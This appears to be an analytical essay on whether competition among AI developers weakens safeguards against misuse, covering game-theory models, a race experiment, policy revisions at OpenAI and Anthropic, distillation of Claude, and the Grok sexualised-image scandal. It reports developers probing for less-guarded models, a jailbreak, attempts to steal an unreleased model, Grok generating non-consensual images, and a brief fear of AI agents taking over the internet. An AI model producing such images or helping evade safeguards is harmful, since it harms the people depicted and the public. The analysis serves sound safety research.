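If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is a 10% chance of losing control. Above it, each side wants to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if either doubts the other. The limit doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of a rival's victory can't by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

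The heads of two leading developers have described their own position this way. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and neither man had to act on his. Some leaders may also value winning much more than the essay assumes. One reader replied that a person who hopes advanced AI will save them from ageing and death has a strong private reason to hurry.

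The essay's argument is convincing for AI that would destroy its own makers. For misuse, D is only the part of the loss that the developer bears. If that part is a tenth of the value assumed in the essay's example, the limit on q rises from 10% to 53%, and the prisoner's dilemma holds for most realistic values of q.

The delay example shows the same thing. Suppose each developer would make $60 million more by releasing while its rival waits than by waiting too, and that waiting while its rival releases would still cost it $100 million.

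| Share of the harm each developer pays for | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival releases | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ($40 million) | Release | Release | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% ($80 million) | Wait | Release | Stag hunt |
| 50% ($200 million) | Wait | Wait | Neither, since both wait regardless |

At 10%, both developers release and pay $40 million each, when waiting together would have cost them $10 million each. They would break a promise to wait unless it were enforced. At 20%, each would wait if it were confident that the other was waiting too. So whether the race over safeguards is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on the law, and a government can change that by changing who pays.

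### Reputation, customers and regulation

The models leave out several things that might restrain a developer even when it pays little in damages. One of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident that helped turn Americans against nuclear power. In the delay example, a developer with a rival and a 10% share of the harm would wait after all if waiting also saved it more than $60 million in expected reputational damage.

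That is plausible for a spectacular attack that investigators trace to one model, but less so for fraud, because victims of a cloned voice seldom know which company's software made it. A backlash may also hit all developers, including the careful ones, in which case reputational damage is a weak incentive, like any other shared loss.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, since a safer product is often a better one. It also finds that developers neglect research on rare catastrophes. Competition gives them less reason to prevent misuse as well, because the victims are often not their customers. A company will look for another supplier if its chatbot gives clients false information, but it loses nothing when the same model helps a criminal rob a stranger. Honest customers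 mostly notice safeguards against misuse when they block a harmless request.

Including customers in an economic model of AI safety can change its policy implications. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that bargains with firms that use its AI and compete with one another. An earlier model without this bargaining implied that weak safety regulation could backfire, but that effect disappears in the newer model.

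If regulation makes the rival wait as well, the cost of a month's delay in the example falls from $100 million back towards $10 million, and the developer no longer objects to waiting. The models usually assume that an outside authority can impose such a rule. But governments compete too, and Bengio and colleagues note that a country may hesitate to slow its own developers if it thinks other countries won't do the same.

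Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, did include a simple form of regulation, a chance that someone catches an unsafe developer and it loses that round's earnings. In their model, developers who skip precautions work s times as fast as the others but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and s is 1.5, the results depend on the probability of that setback:

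- above 78%, developers choose safety without any pressure
- between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but they race
- below 33%, they do best as a group by skipping precautions

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful only in the middle range of risk and may do harm below it. They found the same pattern when a setback also hurt the other racers. However, they measure social welfare as the average payoff of the developers in the race, which excludes everyone else. The laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also excludes people outside the race. A developer whose AI system helps criminals rob thousands of strangers, at little risk to itself, would fall into the lowest range, where Han and colleagues' results favour letting developers move quickly.

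## Checking whether competition has changed what developers do

Race models show when a close rival would push a developer to weaken its safeguards. To find out whether this has happened, researchers have to study a few companies that seldom publish how long they tested a model or why they dropped a precaution, so most of the evidence comes from leaks, policy documents and public statements.

### What good evidence would look like

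Suppose a developer cuts its safety testing from 60 days to 20 in the year after a strong rival enters its market. The timing fits the claim that competition caused the cut, and the evidence would be stronger if the developer's staff said that managers had cited the rival. But a company's stated reasons can be misleading, because it may hide a commercial motive or blame its rivals for a cut it wanted to make anyway.

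A comparison case helps more. Suppose a second developer, with no new rival, went from 60 days to 40 in the same year because automated tests had become quicker. The part of the cut that competition explains is then

(60 − 20) − (60 − 40) = 20 days

or half of it. This holds only if nothing else set the two companies apart, such as a new law, a change of leadership, or a model so like its predecessor that it needed fewer tests. Days are also a crude measure, since 20 days of good testing can find more than 60 days of bad. It would be better to run the same attacks on each company's models before and after the rival appeared.

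No such comparison exists for the best-known cases, so an assessor has to judge how many of these conditions each one meets.

### An experiment with 338 people

In an experiment, researchers can control conditions that they cannot control in a market. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, put them in pairs and gave each person the role of a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

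In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more straight away: 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

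**maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafe**

and the maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and people with a taste for risk to play unsafe more often. But the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe moves about equally often, and a standard test of risk preferences didn't predict people's choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

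They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has weaker support. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But when the player's own last move had been unsafe and the rival's safe, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

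Both patterns are exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which some players copy their rival's last move, and it reproduced the broad differences between the groups. This is modest support, because they chose the simulated players' strategies after seeing the data, and the simulation fitted best when they added a lot of random behaviour.

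The game's rules make it more decisive than most contests between real AI developers, which may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds wins 100 points instead of 50. Even in the 90% group, that single move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player still wins 90 points on average.

Researchers studying companies can't use this experiment to estimate the size of any effect. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without one. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas misuse mostly hurts outsiders. Companies also have lawyers, reputations, and employees who may resign or talk to the press. The experiment is more useful as a hint to look for developers relaxing their safeguards after a rival has done so.

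### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, and other outlets repeated the story, including Semafor (*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The *Financial Times* spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and found that the tests had also become less thorough (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Some researchers inside the company said it no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons.

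OpenAI explained the change differently. The Decoder reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on severe risks, said automation had allowed it to strike "a good balance". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, OpenAI added that reasoning techniques let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had therefore built automated tests that could keep up, and still had experts do slower, deeper checks.

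The two explanations are compatible, since a company may release models more often both because the technology allows it and because its rivals do. GPT-4 is a poor baseline because it was a large step, and a small update to a known model needs fewer new tests. But automation doesn't explain why testers thought the work had become careless. The timing and the staff's account support the competition claim, but the reports concern one company, so they can't separate the effect of competition from that of a change in how everyone builds models.

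OpenAI's testing sometimes lasted longer. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks in autumn 2026, which was long enough for OpenAI to fix the weakness SecureBio found.

In October 2024 Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) says on its page about the policy that the shorter interval led to rushed work, and that staff had needed three extra days to finish one round properly. This is believable, so an assessor shouldn't assume that less frequent testing is worse without looking at what the tests found.

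Documentation can fall behind in the same way. Since July 2026, Anthropic's regular risk reports have only had to cover the models and activities that existed on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic again said this was for thoroughness. But it releases a new Claude model every few months, so a report can be missing the newest one when it is published. Readers then have to rely on the shorter-term documents that accompany each release.

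### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 update said that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately attacked the clause.

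It has some logic, since a strict developer can do less to lower g once a careless one offers the same ability. But some attackers don't know about the careless model or find it less useful, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would help them.

The fourth condition limits how far this could go, if "more protective" means more protective than the rival. Suppose protection runs from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 30. OpenAI could then go down to just above 30, and so could every other developer with a similar clause. They could all end up near the least protective company's level without any of them dropping below it.

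The clause is good evidence that OpenAI had competition in mind when it wrote its rules, but it doesn't show that the company has lowered a safeguard, since OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause. The same document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also commits the company to halting development of any model with critical capabilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

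The same update also removed persuasion from OpenAI's framework, a change with no obvious connection to rivals. This ended a mandatory check on whether its models could help spread disinformation. Under OpenAI's stated criteria, the framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and impossible to reverse in time. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and most propaganda does not cause that much harm. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse. An assessor who attributed every relaxed rule to competition would be wrong about this one, or at least would have no evidence for the claim.

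Anthropic's case is stronger, because the company itself cited competition. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised that Anthropic would stop if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before stricter safeguards were ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and release. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that general promise.

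Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its thresholds were ambiguous, because models passed quick tests of biological knowledge while slower studies were inconclusive about the real danger. Second, governments had shifted their focus from safety to economic competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to put in place the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later, more capable models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

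Anthropic's statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, was blunter and mentioned "heightened competition". By July, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself called this a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

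The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals are doing. They apply to models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | Delay as long as needed to contain catastrophic risk, while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
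| One rival adopts a better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Rivals are close and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

People who make the competition claim worry about the situation in the last row. Anthropic's old promise would have applied in that situation, but its new ones don't.

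This is the clearest known case of a developer weakening a commitment and giving rivalry as a reason. It meets two of the conditions for good evidence, timing and a stated reason, but other explanations remain. Ambiguous thresholds and a safeguard that nobody knows how to build would have caused trouble even without rivals. The stated reason may also be self-serving, because blaming competition makes the decision look less like a choice.

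The revision changed a promise about the future. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It also promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, or better ones, whatever its rivals do. For novel weapons, it plans to extend those protections to more topics, but it recommends that the industry as a whole go further and adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. The difference between the plan and the recommendation is roughly what Anthropic thinks safety requires but won't promise to do alone. So far, the revision is evidence about that difference, but it doesn't show that g has risen for any model now on sale.

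### Copying Claude

A developer can also compete more directly through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic attributes its largest distillation case to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and the results helped to train three successive versions of Qwen. Anthropic also says that in ten days Moonshot AI forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

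The competition claim depends on whether Anthropic is right that safeguards don't carry over to the copy. It is certainly right about classifiers, bans and identity checks, which run on its own systems and not inside the model. Refusals are less clear, because a model trained on another's answers could learn to refuse from any refusals among them. But these campaigns mostly collected answers to programming, reasoning and agent tasks, which Claude seldom has a reason to refuse, so the copies would have had few refusals to learn from.

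SaferAI's tests are consistent with Anthropic's account but do not prove it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, and its developer, Z.ai, is among the companies Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. But a developer that copies a rival's abilities can still train its model to refuse and add classifiers to its own service, so weak safeguards in a copied model reflect the developer's decisions as well as the copying. To separate the two effects, testers would need to compare distilled models with models the same developers built without distillation.

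Copying probably widens the gap between capabilities and safeguards, because it saves a developer months of work on capabilities but none on safeguards. Competition can weaken protection in this way.

Z.ai's campaign also shows that competition can encourage stronger safeguards. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Anthropic saw Z.ai's staff switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they judged their safeguards weaker. Strong safeguards against hacking therefore make a developer's product harder to copy, which is a commercial reason to have them. Anthropic has responded to distillation with stronger classifiers and identity checks on suspicious accounts, which can also hinder criminals who use fake accounts.

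### Safeguards that developers added anyway

Developers have added many safeguards while competing, so competition doesn't always weaken them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, although it couldn't show that its models were dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic says its own policy pushed staff to develop better classifiers by making safeguards a condition of release. But in the same month it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats it was worried about didn't depend on them.

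Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy its policy in a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and by 2025, 12 companies were publishing or updating one. OpenAI notes that two of its types of safety report parallel Anthropic's and that its criteria for choosing risks draw partly on Meta's. Domingos and Han saw imitation in unsafe moves, but these examples show that developers also imitate one another's precautions.

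Some of this would have happened without any race to the top, because governments in California, New York and Europe have begun to require such frameworks. Publishing a framework also takes little effort, and Anthropic said even the 2025 safeguards came at "reasonable costs". Race models allow for precautions that require little sacrifice, so restraint that requires more is a better test. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, when OpenAI was within about a month of matching the model's hacking ability. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Each company gave up some speed without an agreement that its rivals would do the same, which counts against the idea that competition leaves developers no choice.

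Buyers could reward such decisions. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, and Martin points out in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that it is the world's most valuable AI start-up. The accounting firm KPMG has made Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. But KPMG and other customers may choose Claude for its quality or price, and a rich company can afford better safeguards, so Anthropic's success may be a cause of its caution as much as a result of it.

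Some buyers want fewer restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine developers, reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. It also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, but reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence work. Military demands are a separate matter from safeguards against criminals, but Anthropic's case shows that a developer can lose business by keeping its rules when other suppliers are available.

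### Do developers under the same pressure behave alike?

If competition largely determined their behavior, developers selling similar models to similar customers should have similar safeguards. The institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest comparison available. A panel of seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The scale runs from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

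| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
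| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are all American companies competing for the lead, yet their scores range from 0.65 to 2.66. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Companies evidently have considerable freedom in how they respond to the same market.

That doesn't refute the competition claim, because a single set of grades can't reveal an effect that all the companies share. Competition could lower every company's standards by a similar amount from different starting points. If it lowered each developer's score by half a point, Anthropic would have scored 3.16 without rivals and xAI 1.15, and the gap between them would be the same as it is now.

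The change over time is more relevant, and the leading developers have changed in similar ways. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. This suggests a common cause. Competition is an obvious candidate, but the companies also faced the same change in American politics and the same difficulty in measuring dangerous abilities. They also read one another's policies, so the first company to weaken a pledge may have made it easier for the next.

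Four of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower overall grade in July, and only Meta got a higher one. The institute had added two indicators, on how companies handle serious incidents and on military use, and either could have pulled grades down. Much of the index also covers matters other than misuse, such as whistleblowing and plans for keeping control of very capable AI, so the lower grades don't establish that safeguards got worse.

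Openness affects the grades too. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire hold the top five places, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. A company that tests carefully but says little would do badly, so the companies at the bottom may look worse than they are.

Missing documents explain many of the low grades. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and the reviewers urged Mistral, a French company, to publish a full one. xAI had a framework, but no procedure for deciding on release when a model crossed a threshold. Competition may have contributed, because a company racing to catch up has less time to write and test such plans. For the Chinese companies, however, the index's explanation is that they defer to their government's rules and do little beyond them. Mistral came last even though it works under the European Union's AI Act,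 one of the strictest laws on AI.

The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and also funded Han's part in the race experiment. The two sources are therefore less independent than they look, although neither fact makes the results wrong.

### The September 2026 calls for a slowdown

Developers themselves have made the most direct statement that competition shapes their choices. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma.

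Leaders who call for a joint slowdown imply that they would move more slowly if their rivals did too, which supports the claim that competition affects speed. These calls are weaker evidence about safeguards against misuse, because Amodei's main fear was a loss of control in which swarms of AI agents could take over the internet. A slower pace would still help against misuse, mostly by delaying the rise in u and giving developers more time to prepare.

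There were other reasons to speak up that week. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". American elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were demanding action, so the companies may have hoped to avoid a harsher law by proposing something milder. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the world would know the plan was a bid to capture the regulators.

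Sacks had identified the right test, since a developer that promises to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to change anything until everyone agrees. In July, the Future of Life Institute had made a similar complaint about earlier calls for a pause, which would take effect only if developers in several countries stopped together on terms they could check. In September, Anthropic committed, without waiting for other developers, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees so that they could check its safety procedures and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This access could make it harder for a developer to hide cuts in testing, but it doesn't slow development.

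Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do. Not selling shares costs the company money, and an actual slowdown might too. Martin notes that AI companies' shares fell in the days after the announcements, which gives executives a reason to hesitate even if they meant what they said.

Amodei argued that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. Judging by how far the best Chinese open-weight models lag behind, American developers could slow down by about three months in total before losing their lead in general ability, and by perhaps five to seven months before losing it in hacking.

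This assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace even if American companies slowed down. Anthropic's own evidence on distillation suggests they might not. If they get part of their progress by copying Claude and other American models, slower progress in the United States would slow them down too, and American companies would have more room for caution than Amodei's limit implies.

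## Checking whether weaker safeguards lead to more harm

When a developer relaxes its safeguards, harm increases only if attackers accomplish more as a result, which depends on what they could already do. Attackers gain nothing if they already had an equally useful model with weaker protection.

### Whether blocked attackers give up or move on

Suppose a developer's safeguards turn away 1,000 would-be attackers, and its model would have raised each one's chance of success by u. A share d of them moves to another model, which raises the chance by v, and the rest give up. The safeguards then prevent

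**1,000 × (u − d × v)**

successful attacks. If u is 10 percentage points, they prevent 100 attacks when everyone gives up, 60 when half move to a model that is 80% as useful, and none when everyone finds a model just as good.

Malicious users blocked by one model may switch to another with weaker safeguards, which criminologists call displacement. If nearly all of them switch, one careful developer prevents little harm, and competition does most of its damage by producing a single weakly safeguarded model, however careful the other developers are. If few switch, any developer can add some harm by relaxing a safeguard or prevent some by strengthening one.

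Gleave (2025) assumed displacement in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, telling fellow researchers that "bad actors will gravitate to the most vulnerable model". He gave no data, but some well-equipped groups do this. Z.ai's engineers, who compare models as part of their job, switched to models they judged less guarded when Fable's safeguards spoiled their copying. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate may not make the same effort to switch. The best evidence on such people comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

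### What Grok allowed

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website. In December it built image editing into X, the social network it owns. Anyone with an account could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posted the result publicly in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the image and publish it somewhere else, whereas X combined all of this into one step.

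AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that Grok complied with plain requests, although Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes make it do something unexpected. The organisation collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people were women.

The number of images then rose sharply. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They had AI models classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, classed 12,995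 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) includes a third estimate, by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million | 200,000 |
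| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 3.0 million | 273,000 |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 161,000 | 161,000 |

The estimates agree reasonably well, given their different definitions. The centre counted pictures of people in swimwear. None of the three could check whether the people shown had consented, but AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post, so most of the people depicted probably hadn't asked for the images. The centre's sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

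The weakness behind the fourteenfold surge existed before the surge began. In a week that fell mostly before Musk's post, about half of Grok's images already showed people in minimal clothing. One worker on the image generator estimated that Grok had been complying with about 90% of requests to undress someone since spring 2025. In the formula, g was already high, and N then rose sharply because millions of people saw what the tool would do. The harm from a weak safeguard can therefore stay modest for months and then become enormous within a week.

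Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading nudify websites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. Anyone determined to make such a picture could already do so without Grok, which suggests that many of Grok's users took part because it was easy, free and public.

### What changed after the restrictions

On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users. The share of images made by verified accounts then rose from 22% to nearly 100%, so AI Forensics objected that X was charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. But by 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had dropped below 10%. X then announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, called this "a welcome development".

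A drop from 53% to 10% would remove about four fifths of these images even if Grok had kept posting as many pictures as before. It was posting far fewer, so the actual decline was larger. The safeguards may not explain all of it. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January and Britain followed on 12 January, the day Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, so some users may have been scared off, and others may have lost interest. But such a steep fall within two weeks is hard to explain unless the restrictions caused much of it.

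The restrictions didn't stop everyone. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still dress them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records that Reuters also got sexualised images of people without their consent.

Fontana and colleagues measured the abuse that remained between 19 February and 27 March. They sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed the 50,041 in which it had made an image that was still available. An AI model flagged suspicious cases, and a person then reviewed each of them. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. Leaving out 57 requests from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers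 the figure to 2.94%. The abuse continued throughout the period, and on one day the share rose slightly above 6%.

The 53% and 3% figures can't be compared to measure a change in abuse, because AI Forensics counted everyone in minimal clothing, regardless of who asked or why, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Their study is more informative about who kept making requests. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine people accounted for a fifth. This looks like a persistent minority remaining from a much larger group.

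Some users may have just moved to Grok's own app and website, which X's restrictions didn't cover. AI Forensics reported on 20 January that people could still make sexualised images with Grok, and it had found far more explicit material made outside X. Average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. But most of those days came before X's announcement, and the scandal gave Grok a lot of publicity. Visits to the nudify sites in late January would be a better test, since their traffic had grown by only 4% in the six months to October.

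Even if everyone had moved to a private tool, the harm per image might have fallen. ISD's *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that public humiliation was a common motive, and Grok had been publishing its pictures beneath women's own posts. A user of a private app has to publish the image somewhere else, and that site may remove it. Removal would do little for someone whose classmates share the picture by phone.

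Committed abusers seem to move to other services when one closes. MrDeepfakes, a large forum for fake pornography, closed in May 2025, about a week after the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked three other sites for a year and found that all three recorded more posts and contributors than MrDeepfakes had in its seven years. Displaced users can't account for growth on that scale, so new people must have joined as well. The study covers sites for sharing images, not the models that make them, but it suggests that a determined community doesn't disband when it loses one service.

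### Was competition to blame?

xAI was under commercial pressure. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and Musk pushed staff to make it more popular, as Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, learned from former employees and internal documents. He championed a new measure of success, the number of seconds that people spent talking to the chatbot. During 2025 xAI relaxed its rules on sexual material and released flirtatious AI companions. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities.

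xAI's rivals also wanted users, yet the biggest AI companies typically kept strict limits on editing pictures of real people. For most of 2025, xAI had two or three people on its safety team, while similar teams at OpenAI and other companies had dozens. xAI had also promoted Grok as edgy from the start, and X had long allowed adult content. Most plausibly, competition gave xAI a reason to seek attention, and the company's own policy determined how it got that attention. A developer that is behind may be more willing to take such a risk because it has less to lose, but one company is too little evidence to generalize from.

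Grok rose into the top ten free apps in January, so the market at first rewarded the company for taking the risk, or at least didn't punish it, while the women and children in the pictures bore the harm. Economic models of misuse predict this externality.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, blames "speed, edginess, and market value". Her article is an opinion piece with little direct evidence of motive, but it includes a useful review of X's documents. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and none of X's three reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". AI Forensics notes that X did list generative AI in general as a significant risk, so the company knew of the general problem.

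No regulator has settled the matter. By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to illegal content but had not closed it. The European Commission hadn't decided its own case by early December. Most of what is known about Grok's safeguards therefore comes from researchers, journalists and former employees.

### Why the most guarded Claude models are missing from the record

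The Grok case shows what happened when one company tightened the safeguards on one product. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report allows a comparison between models from the same developer. Its cases, which ran from December 2025 to August 2026, involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a copying case, involved the Fable and Mythos class, which is more capable and more heavily guarded. There are at least three possible explanations for that class's near absence.

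Limited access was the obvious barrier to misusing Mythos. Only selected organisations could use it, so a criminal would have had to break in or deceive somebody. Attackers evidently didn't lack interest, because at least one tried to get an unreleased Claude model. This Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, stole access keys from one AI company, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

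Limited access can't explain why Fable is absent, because it went on general sale in early June. But it was available for less than three of the nine months, with an interruption after the June jailbreak, so people had much less time to misuse it. The activist who attacked European political parties was at work in the spring, before Fable came out. Investigators also need time to find a case, so any misuse in August could easily have come too late for the report.

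A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the report contained 20 independent cases, and attackers would have picked Fable for 40% of their work whenever it was on sale. Fable was on sale for about a quarter of the period, so each case had a 10% chance of involving it. The chance that none did is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If delays in detection halve the useful period, the chance rises to 36%. Time on the market could therefore produce the gap even if safeguards had no effect.

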